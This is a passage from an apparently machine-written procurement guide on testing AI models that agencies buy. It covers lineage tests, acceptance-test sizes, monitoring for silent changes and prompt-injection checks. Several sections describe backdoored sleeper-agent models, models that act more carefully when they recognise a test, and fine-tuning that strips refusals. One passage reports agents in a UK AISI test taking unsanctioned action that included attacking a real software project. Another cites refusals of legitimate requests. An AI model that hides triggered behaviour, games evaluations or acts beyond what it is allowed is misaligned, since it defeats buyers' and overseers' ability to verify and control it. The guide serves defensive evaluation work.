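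The Upstage dispute shows why a tester needs to know how similar unrelated models are. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) provides a way to calculate this. Its null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so a tester can rearrange them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Units in the same position, such as unit 17 in each model, should still be alike if one model derives from the other, but have no special reason to be alike if the two began independently.

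The tester can therefore run a permutation test like the one for batches of answers, but shuffle the units of one model. If none of 999 shuffles matches as closely as the real order, p is 0.001, because the real order counts as one of 1,000 orders. The result is valid whatever data the developers trained on, so two models don't fail just because both learned from the same web pages. The researchers tried their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent.

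A dishonest seller could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units before delivery. The researchers developed a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same inputs, so it still works after such tricks and when the architectures differ. It does not give exact p-values, but in their experiments it reliably separated related models from unrelated ones. It can also identify individual components with a shared origin, so it suits a case like Naver's, where a mostly original model included one part that was not original.

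A buyer with no particular base model in mind has to compare the product with many candidates. If it tests an independent model against 200 of them and treats any p-value below 0.01 as a match, it should expect about two false matches. It could lower the cut-off to 0.00005 (0.01 ÷ 200), but that would take at least 19,999 shuffles per candidate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing lineage methods for neglecting this kind of problem. Most of these methods use a threshold chosen by experiment or name the most similar candidate, with no guarantee about how often they are wrong. Naming the most similar candidate is especially risky when the true base model isn't on the list.

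### Testing only the answers

An agency that rents a model can't compare weights. The tests in the previous section check whether an endpoint serves a particular model, whereas a lineage test has to detect a base model after someone has deliberately changed it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker further trained or quantised the base, and as unrelated if its maker trained it independently from scratch.

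*Stemma* (2026) compares a suspect model's text answers with the source model's scores for each possible next token. The tester therefore needs internal access to the source model but only ordinary access to the suspect. An agency has internal access to an open-weight source but would need the developer's help with a closed one. The method assumes that the seller hasn't adapted the product to detect the test questions or alter its replies to them. This assumption is reasonable for an honest firm with poor records, but much less so for one hiding a banned base model.

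Another approach uses the order of a model's training data. Models tend to retain recent examples slightly better than early ones, and traces of this pattern survive fine-tuning. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that takes the base model's training texts and checks whether the suspect model predicts the later ones better. Because the base developer shuffled the texts at random, an independent model's predictions should correlate with that order only by chance. In tests of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, for all but six.

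That is extremely strong evidence, but few buyers could obtain it. The tester needs to know the order of the training data, which most developers keep secret. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. The tests also require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models for comparison. The agency with the document assistant couldn't run this test on its own, but the developer of Model A could run it and report the result.

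### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Suppose a company sends a million questions to a closed model and uses the answers to train a new model that starts from random weights. The new model may pick up much of the original's knowledge, style and mistakes, but the company has copied none of the original's weights.

Tests for copied weights should find nothing, because the two models started independently. The company's training logs would also look genuine, with a loss that starts high and falls. Testing the order of the training data is unlikely to help either, since the new model learned from the original's answers, not its training texts.

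Similar answers are only weak evidence that one model was built from another. People publish AI-written text online, so a developer can train on another model's answers without meaning to. Two companies may also have bought the same set of example answers from a contractor. Even if the resemblance is too close for chance, it may not show which model was trained on the other's answers.

Better evidence would come from records. The original developer may have logs of an account that sent huge numbers of systematic questions, and the new model's developer has the data used to train it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* also includes a test of whether a model produced a given text, which an auditor might be able to use on that training data. But the new model's developer decides which files to hand over, and may have rewritten the original model's answers.

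South Korea's definition leaves some doubt about whether distillation is allowed. Ryu said teams should train on data they had "secured independently". A team could argue that this includes answers it paid for from another company's model, while a critic could call that another form of free-riding. A buyer that cares about distillation should say in the contract whether it is allowed and require the seller to list any models whose answers it deliberately trained on.

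### When building on another model is allowed

Using an open-weight model as a base is normal and often sensible. It saves the cost of pre-training, and the buyer may get a better product for less money. Upstage did this openly before the contest. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* lists Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, as the base of a model that Upstage released in 2023. Naver's encoder was also open source, but Naver lost because the contest's rule was stricter than the encoder's licence.

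Licences do differ, even among the four models in the contest's second round, which 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, compared:

| Model | May a company fine-tune it and sell the result? |
|---|---|
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 and SK Telecom's A.X K2 | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | Yes, but the new model's name must begin with "Solar", and its screens and documents must display "Built with Solar" |
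| Motif 3 Beta | Only with Motif's written permission |

An integrator could therefore fine-tune K-EXAONE for an agency and rename it without breaking the licence. If it did the same with Solar Open 2 and removed every mention of Solar, it would breach Upstage's terms and make the base model harder for the agency to identify. Apache 2.0 doesn't require a seller to name the base model on the product, so an agency that wants to know the lineage has to ask for it in the contract.

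## What should an acceptance test measure, and how large must it be?

An agency can confirm which model it received and which base model that came from, but the product may still do its job badly. The acceptance test is the agency's best chance to discover this while it can still refuse to pay.

### What acceptance changes in law

Acceptance is the government's formal acknowledgement that a delivery meets the contract. Before acceptance, the agency can reject the product and make the contractor correct it. After it, the contractor is entitled to payment, and the agency loses most of its right to complain about faults it could have found earlier.

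The standard US inspection clause for fixed-price goods makes acceptance "conclusive, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", and any other exceptions in the contract. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would have missed. If a reasonable inspection would have found the defect, the agency is usually bound by its acceptance, even if nobody inspected anything.

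The exceptions prevent a seller from benefiting by hiding a fault well. If acceptance had always been final, Sapa's false certificates would have protected the company once its customers accepted the aluminium.

Suppose the hypothetical document assistant invents a court ruling in one of every ten answers about immigration law. If the agency handles immigration cases but never asked about them during the test, the reseller can argue that any reasonable test would have exposed the problem. The reseller could not argue this if the integrator had secretly sent the agency's test questions to a better model.

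The standard terms for commercial products let the agency demand a repair, a replacement or a lower price after acceptance. But it must act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect, or should have, and before the product's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. A host that keeps updating a model could make the second deadline hard to meet.

The government is also rewriting its main purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Department of Commerce (2025), for instance, gave its contracting officers revised language for Parts 1 to 53. An agency should therefore read the acceptance terms in its own contract and not rely on the traditional wording. It should also write a test period into the contract. The usual payment clause calculates interest on late payments as if acceptance happened seven days after delivery, unless the contract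 specifies another period, and a week is short for the tests described below.

### The government's right to test

GSA's AI clause gives agencies a testing right that many earlier contracts lacked. Will reports that, under the final text, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. According to Zava, the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as the contractor deployed and configured it for users. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for these tests.

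The words "as deployed" are the most useful part for a buyer because an integrator can't satisfy them with a separate demonstration endpoint that runs Model A with different instructions and filters. Zava recommends trying the test route during a pilot, which would show early whether the integrator can provide it.

The June draft went further, letting the government test at any time without warning and keep its benchmarks secret beforehand, according to Pullin and colleagues. Neither Will nor Zava mentions surprise tests when describing the final clause, so an agency that wants them should say so in its order.

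The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem. But suspending a product is different from rejecting it, and a right to run tests doesn't define what counts as failing. The order needs its own pass marks and should say whether the agency pays during a suspension.

Vague pass criteria would cause disputes. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supported testing for bias but didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. If two trained markers can't agree on whether an answer breaks a rule, a seller can reasonably contest the result.

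OMB's April 2025 memo on using AI, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights, benefits or safety. An agency that can't see the model or its code can query the service and study the answers instead. The Defense Department's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems treats testing as starting early and continuing after the system enters service.

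Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the department aims to put the newest models into service within 30 days of public release. It can run thousands of test questions in that time, but only if it has already written them.

### Who can run the tests

The agency's own staff are well suited to judge accuracy because they know what a good answer about their files looks like. But they may not know how to test security, and few small agencies can spare people to write a thousand questions.

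GSA can spread some of the cost of testing across agencies. Its USAi platform, which opened in August 2025, lets agencies try and compare models from several developers. But agencies test the models as GSA provides them, so a good result is weak evidence about an integrator's fine-tuned version.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the technical skill to do more. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own machines. It found that agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on how to choose automated benchmarks, run them and report the results. An agency can follow that guidance even if CAISI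 never examines the product it is buying.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) focuses on the most capable models and tries to identify risks before their public release. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it tests them under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. This is a good way to find out the worst a model could do, but an agency's users will use the model in a different configuration.

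The version tested may also differ from the version the buyer receives. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help. One of those two was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so a buyer of the released model would have to ask the developer what had changed since that snapshot.

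The agency will therefore usually have to test the integrator's product itself or hire a laboratory to do so. The laboratory should send its results straight to the agency so that no seller can change them.

### A test for the document assistant

The agency investigates crime, and the assistant runs with the integrator's safety filter instead of the developer's. A reasonable test might look like this, with example numbers that an agency would adjust to its own risks:

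| What to measure | Method | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,000 past requests that staff have already answered | At least 920 correct, which supports a true rate above 90% |
| Serious errors, such as invented law | 299 further requests | None, which supports a true rate below 1% |
| Unwanted refusals | 300 genuine casework requests about crime | At most 6 refused, which supports a true rate below 4% |
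| Safeguards | 300 requests for help in committing a crime | At least 290 refused, which supports a true rate above 94% |
| Security | 299 files in which testers have hidden instructions | The assistant obeys none |
| Data handling | Fake restricted files, and searches from accounts without access | No restricted text appears |
| Comparison with the developer's results | The developer's published tests, repeated on the assistant | No fall larger than the contract allows |

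Accuracy and serious errors need separate pass marks. An assistant that leaves a minor date out of 8% of its summaries would score 92% overall, and so would one that makes false accusations in 8% of them. The first may still save staff a lot of time, but the second is unusable.

The agency should also measure how often the assistant refuses legitimate requests and how often it answers requests it should refuse. A filter that blocks everything about crime would get full marks for safeguards but make the assistant useless to investigators. Even harmless requests can trigger refusals. When *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on simple puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of attempts.

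The assistant needs a security test because it reads files written by outsiders. Someone could submit a form containing instructions to the model, such as an order to omit part of the record. Testers can plant harmless instructions of this kind and check whether the assistant follows them. But passing all 299 trials shows only that the assistant resisted the methods the testers tried. Real attackers can keep trying until something works and then use it every time, so the result doesn't measure how often their attacks will succeed.

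Checking a system's answers can show that one user's search brings up another user's restricted files, but not whether the integrator keeps a copy of every question or trains another product on them. For that, the agency needs contract terms, logs and perhaps an inspection.

Comparing the agency's results with the developer's also takes care. The developer of Model A reported that version 2 refused 98 of 100 criminal requests with the developer's own filter on. Suppose the agency writes 100 similar requests, and the assistant refuses 91. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 6% of the time, so some doubt would remain about whether the assistant really refuses less often. With 1,000 requests each, a fall from 980 to 910 would leave no real doubt. The agency must also match the developer's method. If the developer counted a partial answer as a refusal and the agency doesn't,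 the scores will differ even for the same model.

### How many questions are enough

For rare but serious errors, the agency can work out the size of the test from the error rate it's willing to tolerate. If the assistant makes such an error in a share p of its answers, the chance that n answers contain none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is 1%, the chance of 299 clean answers is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if the agency sees 299 clean answers, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 clean answers, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is also just under 5%. In general, n clean answers support a rate below approximately 3 ÷ n.

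A test that allows no errors at all is hard on good sellers. The table shows three tests, each of which gives an assistant with a 1% error rate only a 5% chance of passing:

| Questions | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | More than 99% |

An assistant with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the contract allows, would still fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time. The longest test protects the agency just as well and would almost never reject that assistant. Most of the questions cost little to run, so the main expense is writing and marking them.

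The agency has to choose the test before it sees any results. Suppose it starts with 299 questions, sees one error, and decides to continue to 473 because a 473-question test allows one error. An assistant with a 1% error rate would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. If the agency keeps adding questions until the seller passes, each extension raises that chance further.

Marking mistakes can also invalidate the calculation. If a marker wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a perfect assistant has only about a 0.2% chance of finishing 299 questions with no recorded error. A person should therefore review every reported serious error, and also a sample of the passes, because a marker can miss real errors. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to mark the others. When a second model checked the answers marked wrong, it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right.

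### Why repeated questions count for less

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An agency can easily violate independence by asking 100 questions ten times each and counting the answers as 1,000 trials.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to count repeated attempts as if they were separate tasks. In one experiment, a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so the result varied for only 35. When a task always gives the same result, repeating it reveals no more about how the agent would do on other tasks than the first attempt did.

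Statisticians adjust for this with a measure of how alike repeated results are, ρ, which runs from 0 (no more alike than results on different tasks) to 1 (always the same). For m attempts at each task, the equivalent number of independent trials is:

total attempts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In that experiment, about a third of the variation came from differences between attempts at the same task, so ρ was about 0.66. The 1,024 attempts therefore gave about as much information as 182 independent trials (1,024 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.66)).

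Repetition is more useful for comparing two systems on the same fixed questions. Because most tasks gave stable results, chance moved the agent's total score by only about 1 percentage point between sessions, compared with the 1.75 points predicted by the simple formula for independent trials. An agency could therefore detect a fairly small difference between the assistant and another endpoint by giving both the same questions several times.

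The second condition, that the test resembles real use, is harder to satisfy. Suppose that 2% of the agency's requests concern immigration law, and the assistant makes serious errors in 30% of those and in no others. Its overall error rate is 0.6%, which is within the limit. A test of 299 typical requests would include about six on immigration law, and the assistant would have a 12% chance of making no serious errors on those six. The agency would then accept the product without learning that it is dangerous for one group of people. If errors in a subject could do serious harm, that subject needs its own 299 questions.

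### Why a single try can hide unreliable answers

Kelly and colleagues measured consistency directly. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variations. One example was how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers estimated from the results how often a model would answer all four variations in a group correctly four times in a row, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

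| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when the models had to be right every time. A buyer comparing single-try scores, which are the ones usually reported, might think the two models were nearly interchangeable.

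The failures also clustered. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right much more often than the roughly 70% of the time expected if each try had an independent 97.8% chance of success, because its mistakes fell on relatively few questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

These two kinds of failure call for different tests. Repeating a question exposes an assistant that is right only some of the time, but it doesn't reveal failures on questions nobody thought to ask. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four variations contained any failure, usually only one variation had failed. The agency could therefore write four versions of each of 100 of its requests, run every version four times, and use the rest of its effort on entirely different requests.

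An integrator's settings also affect consistency. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less before each answer, its score for solving a group on all 16 tries fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, although it could still solve almost every group at least once. An integrator that reduced reasoning to save money would make the assistant less dependable, and a test that allowed several attempts might miss the drop. The agency should specify the reasoning setting in the contract and test with that setting.

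These percentages won't apply to an agency's work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. A document assistant that handles only typed text would avoid most of those errors, but one that reads scanned forms and charts might not.

### When fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of ordinary instructions, its rate of harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Adding examples of safe refusals to the training data reduced the damage but didn't fully undo it.

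Those models are now old, and developers have had three years to respond. Some screen customers' fine-tuning data and test the resulting models. But later experiments do not justify assuming that the problem is gone.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task could change its behavior much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious or dangerous answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Training on an agency's case files is much less likely to cause such a change than training on deliberately insecure code, but a test of only the task the model was trained for would have missed the change in GPT-4o.

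Some safeguards last longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a language model's original training data. The model still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning designed to teach it. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A safeguard that lasts in one kind of model may therefore fail in another.

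A safety filter that runs as a separate program is easier to preserve, because fine-tuning the model doesn't alter the filter. The filter may still miss dangerous answers if the fine-tuned model phrases them in a way it doesn't recognise. For the document assistant, the agency depends on the integrator's filter and whatever refusals the model still makes after fine-tuning.

Whether an integrator's version needs its own safety tests depends on what it changed:

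- After fine-tuning, or a switch to a different base model, someone should repeat all the safety and security tests.
- After a change to the standing instructions or filters, someone should repeat the tests of refusals and security.
- After quantisation, a comparison with the original on the same questions may be enough, with a full repeat if the results differ.
- If the integrator changed none of these, the agency can reasonably rely on the developer's safety results, though it still has to test accuracy and security with its own files.

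Integrators may lack the expertise to test for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a small firm shouldn't have to invent such tests. The developer, CAISI or a specialist laboratory could run them on the fine-tuned version. If nobody can, the agency should know that the developer's results are for a different set of weights, and it may decide to buy the unmodified model.

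### Versions prepared for the test

A seller can pass a test with a product that customers don't get. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a score that put Meta second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

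Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but a buyer who saw only the ranking would have expected a much better chat model than the one on offer. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected of developers, and changed its rules.

A seller can also choose its best result from many attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, one would have scored highest by luck. An integrator that can practise on the agency's acceptance test could also pick its best result, or fine-tune the assistant on the questions.

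Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions to show what the test involved and kept the other 432 private. An agency can make its test fairer to bidders by giving them a similar sample.

Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model runs on someone else's machines, because the integrator and the host can record any question the agency sends. A question is therefore fully secret only the first time it is used. The agency should replace some of its questions before every new test and keep a reserve that it has never sent to any seller. If the assistant scored much higher on old questions than on new ones, that would suggest someone had prepared it for the old ones.

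### Models that recognise a test

Even when the integrator is honest, a model can behave differently in a test than in everyday use. It can detect signs of a test, such as an artificial story or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave, and then act more carefully.

This complicates the UK institute's findings about an incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took what UK AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute investigated why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked a real software project. In October it reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario, but that their output more often included statements that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both. The agency would face the same uncertainty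 if its assistant refused every artificial request for help with a crime.

Mixing test questions into normal work makes them harder for both a model and a dishonest router to recognise. The agency can also grade a random sample of answers that staff have already received, which leaves no test for the model to recognise. Everyday work provides many chances to measure accuracy and unwanted refusals this way, but few to measure safeguards, because staff rarely ask for help with a crime. Testers have to write those requests themselves.

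The institute's incident is also a reason to be careful with live tests. If the assistant can send email or change records, the agency should test those functions with dummy accounts and copies of its files, on a network that can't reach real people. These precautions give the model more clues that it is being tested, but the agency may have to accept that to avoid doing harm.

### Behavior that appears only on rare inputs

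Someone who controls part of a model's training can make it behave normally except when a particular word, date or topic appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior, and training on examples designed to provoke it sometimes taught the model to hide it better.

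No test of practical size can rule this out. If one request in a million happens to contain the trigger, a test of 2,995 requests would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. An agency that sends 10,000 requests every working day would encounter it two or three times a year. The person who planted the trigger could also send it deliberately by including it in a form submitted to the agency.

Testers are more likely to find a hidden behavior if they have access to the model's weights and training records. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, like most government buyers, could only send the model questions, and it failed. The experiment involved only four teams and one model, so it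 can't show how much access helps in general. But the result is what one would expect, because a trigger that almost never appears in users' requests may appear hundreds of times in the training data used to plant it.

Researchers at Anthropic also found in 2024 that a simple program could use a model's internal activity to predict very accurately when one of their sleeper agents was about to misbehave. But they had planted the behavior themselves, and a trigger planted by someone else in another way might leave a different pattern or one that is harder to find.

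The agency can't inspect the weights of Model A, because the model is closed. It can ask for the integrator's fine-tuning examples and search them for odd recurring phrases. It can also have a specialist repeat the fine-tuning, if the host allows this, and compare how the two versions behave. Neither check covers the developer's original training, so for that the agency has to rely on the developer or on an outside evaluator that the developer has allowed to inspect the model.

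## How would a buyer learn that the model has changed after acceptance?

An acceptance test measures the assistant as it was in the week of the test. If the model runs on a host's machines, the developer, the host and the integrator can all change the system afterwards. The agency will learn of a change only if someone reports it, staff notice it, or the agency's own tests detect it.

### Changes an integrator may not hear about

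| Change | Who makes it | Would the integrator know? |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Developer | Usually, from an announcement, though its software may switch automatically if it requests only "Model A" |
| Retirement of the old version | Developer or host | Yes, they normally announce a date |
| Lower precision | Host | Often not |
| New filters or instructions | Integrator, host or developer | Yes for its own, but perhaps not for a filter that another firm adjusts |
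| New routing | Integrator or host | Yes for its own router, probably not for the host's |
| Faults | Any of them | Only after someone notices |

An honest integrator can therefore tell the agency that nothing has changed and be wrong. Some developers make public promises about changes that customers can't see. Anthropic, for instance, said in 2025 that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. An agency can ask its host for the same promise in writing, but it would still need tests to check whether the host kept it.

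### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model. At the time, customers could use Claude directly from Anthropic or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. How much this affected customers depended on where they bought the model:

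| Service | Share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | Fix completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | 16% in the worst hour | 16 September |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | 18 September |
| Google Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | 16 September |

At those rates, an agency that sent 10,000 requests a day through Bedrock would have had about 18 misrouted on the worst day. On Vertex AI, where fewer than one request in 250,000 was misrouted, it would probably have had none. But the fault affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

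The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers using Google's chips. It made Claude occasionally pick tokens it should almost never pick, so some answers contained odd characters or broken code. The third fault came from the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for those chips. It made a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes return the wrong ones. Neither fault affected customers on the other companies' clouds.

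None of the three faults changed the model's weights. A customer who had specified the exact version would still have been affected, and a hash of the model's files would have matched throughout.

Anthropic tests its systems before and after changing them, but The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. The tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The faults also overlapped, and Anthropic's engineers, quoted by InfoQ (2025), explained that each produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so users' reports did not point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations its engineers could read. Government buyers usually want even stricter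 limits, which makes it more important that they can describe a fault themselves.

An agency using the model through another company's cloud could also have misread the developer's announcements. On 12 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported mitigations for every cause and no ongoing issues. According to FAUN.dev, a news site for programmers, the routing fix was not complete on Vertex AI until 16 September and on Bedrock until 18 September.

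The case also shows a weakness in using the developer's endpoint as a reference to check which model is answering. In late August, an agency that compared Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's own service might have found a difference and suspected Amazon, even though the faults were mostly on Anthropic's side.

### Notice under GSA's clause

GSA's AI clause requires the contractor to report certain changes within seven calendar days. According to Will, the final text covers material changes that make the model's answers more biased or less truthful, worsen its performance, or weaken its safeguards. Zava says the notice must explain what changed and why, how the contractor evaluated the change, and what harm the contractor found.

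The seven days start when someone identifies the change, so the agency gets no advance warning. Suppose the clause had applied in 2025 to a contractor using Claude on Bedrock, and the contractor had learned of the routing fault from Anthropic's report on 17 September. Its deadline for telling the agency would have been 24 September, six days after the fix was complete. The contractor could also have argued that a fault affecting 0.18% of requests was not material.

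The June draft was stricter. According to Venable, it required at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes. The Business Software Alliance (2026), or BSA, asked GSA to revise the draft's terms on change notices. An agency that wants advance notice of planned changes should put the 30-day requirement in its own order.

The buyer should also ask the seller to report changes that the seller considers improvements. If the integrator tightens the document assistant's safety filter, it may see nothing to report because the safeguards are now stronger. But investigators may find that the assistant now refuses half their casework.

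The clause does help with standard terms that let a seller change a product at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting terms of service, including terms that users accept with a click. The developer's terms with the integrator are harder to override because the clause may not bind the developer.

### Time to test a replacement

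Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side. Zava warns buyers not to read this as a guarantee. It reports a minimum overlap of 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, with documentation for the new version. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June draft already contained both periods and the "reasonable efforts" wording.

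The duty is weaker when another firm controls the model's retirement, as is usually the case when an integrator builds on a closed model. The contractor must then pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. This is realistic, since an integrator can't keep running a model that the developer has switched off. But for a buyer who uses an intermediary, this weaker duty is likely to apply more often than the main one.

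Developers' own notice periods can be longer than GSA's overlap. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told customers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement. That gave them 61 days. But each firm in the chain can use up part of that time. Suppose the developer of Model A gives the same notice, and the integrator has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version, which takes three weeks:

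| Step | If the integrator waits for the agency's approval | If the integrator starts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator receives the notice | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Reseller receives it | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Agency receives it | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| New fine-tuned version is ready | Day 35 | Day 21 |
| Days left to test it before retirement | 26 | 40 |

Waiting for approval leaves less time than the 30-day target in GSA's main rule. An agency can avoid this by requiring the integrator to send it the developer's notice directly and to start work on the successor model immediately. Zava suggests asking for the original notice and the contractor's proposed migration dates together.

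An agency should expect to do this more than once during a long contract. The retired version of Sonnet 4.5 had the date 29 September 2025 in its name, so it lasted about 14 months. Testing tools can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers could use to test models, to shut down the same day Sonnet 4.5 retired. If an agency keeps its questions and marking rules outside any seller's product, it can still run its tests when the product changes.

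### A monitoring plan for the document assistant

The agency also needs to keep testing, because notices can't reveal a change that nobody has identified. It could send the assistant the same 400 questions every week and compare the score with the one at acceptance. The questions should refer to a fixed set of test files, because updates to the agency's own records could otherwise change the answers.

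Each week the agency could add 20 new questions that it has never sent to any seller. Twenty questions are too few to judge accuracy in a single week, but the 260 collected over a quarter are enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points. Comparing that estimate with the score on the old questions could indicate whether someone has prepared the assistant for them. The agency can also replace the most exposed questions in the fixed set with new ones, but it should replace only a few at a time because new questions have no score from the accepted version to compare with.

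The program that runs the test should save every answer, the time, the settings and any version name that the endpoint returns. It should also spread the questions across the week, since a fault may come and go. It would still miss some faults, because four hundred questions a week is only two or three an hour, and a one-hour fault that affected 16% of requests would probably affect none of them. Users noticed the decline in Claude's answers before Anthropic had explained it, so an agency should also give its staff an easy way to report a bad answer and the time they received it.

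### Why weekly tests produce false alarms

Scores move a little by chance even when nothing has changed. If the agency uses the common 5% threshold, each weekly test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Assuming that the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The agency should expect two or three false alarms a year, or about eight if it tracks accuracy, refusals and security separately. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may start to ignore them.

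A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but also makes the test slower to detect real changes. Suppose the assistant scores 92% on average, and chance moves the weekly score with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so that about two-thirds of scores fall between 91% and 93%. The table shows what happens if the assistant's true accuracy then drops by 2 points, to 90%, and stays there:

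| Chance of a false alarm each week | Alarm if the score is below | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting the drop in a given week | Average number of tests needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.4% | 93% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 89.7% | 41% | 37% | 2.7 |
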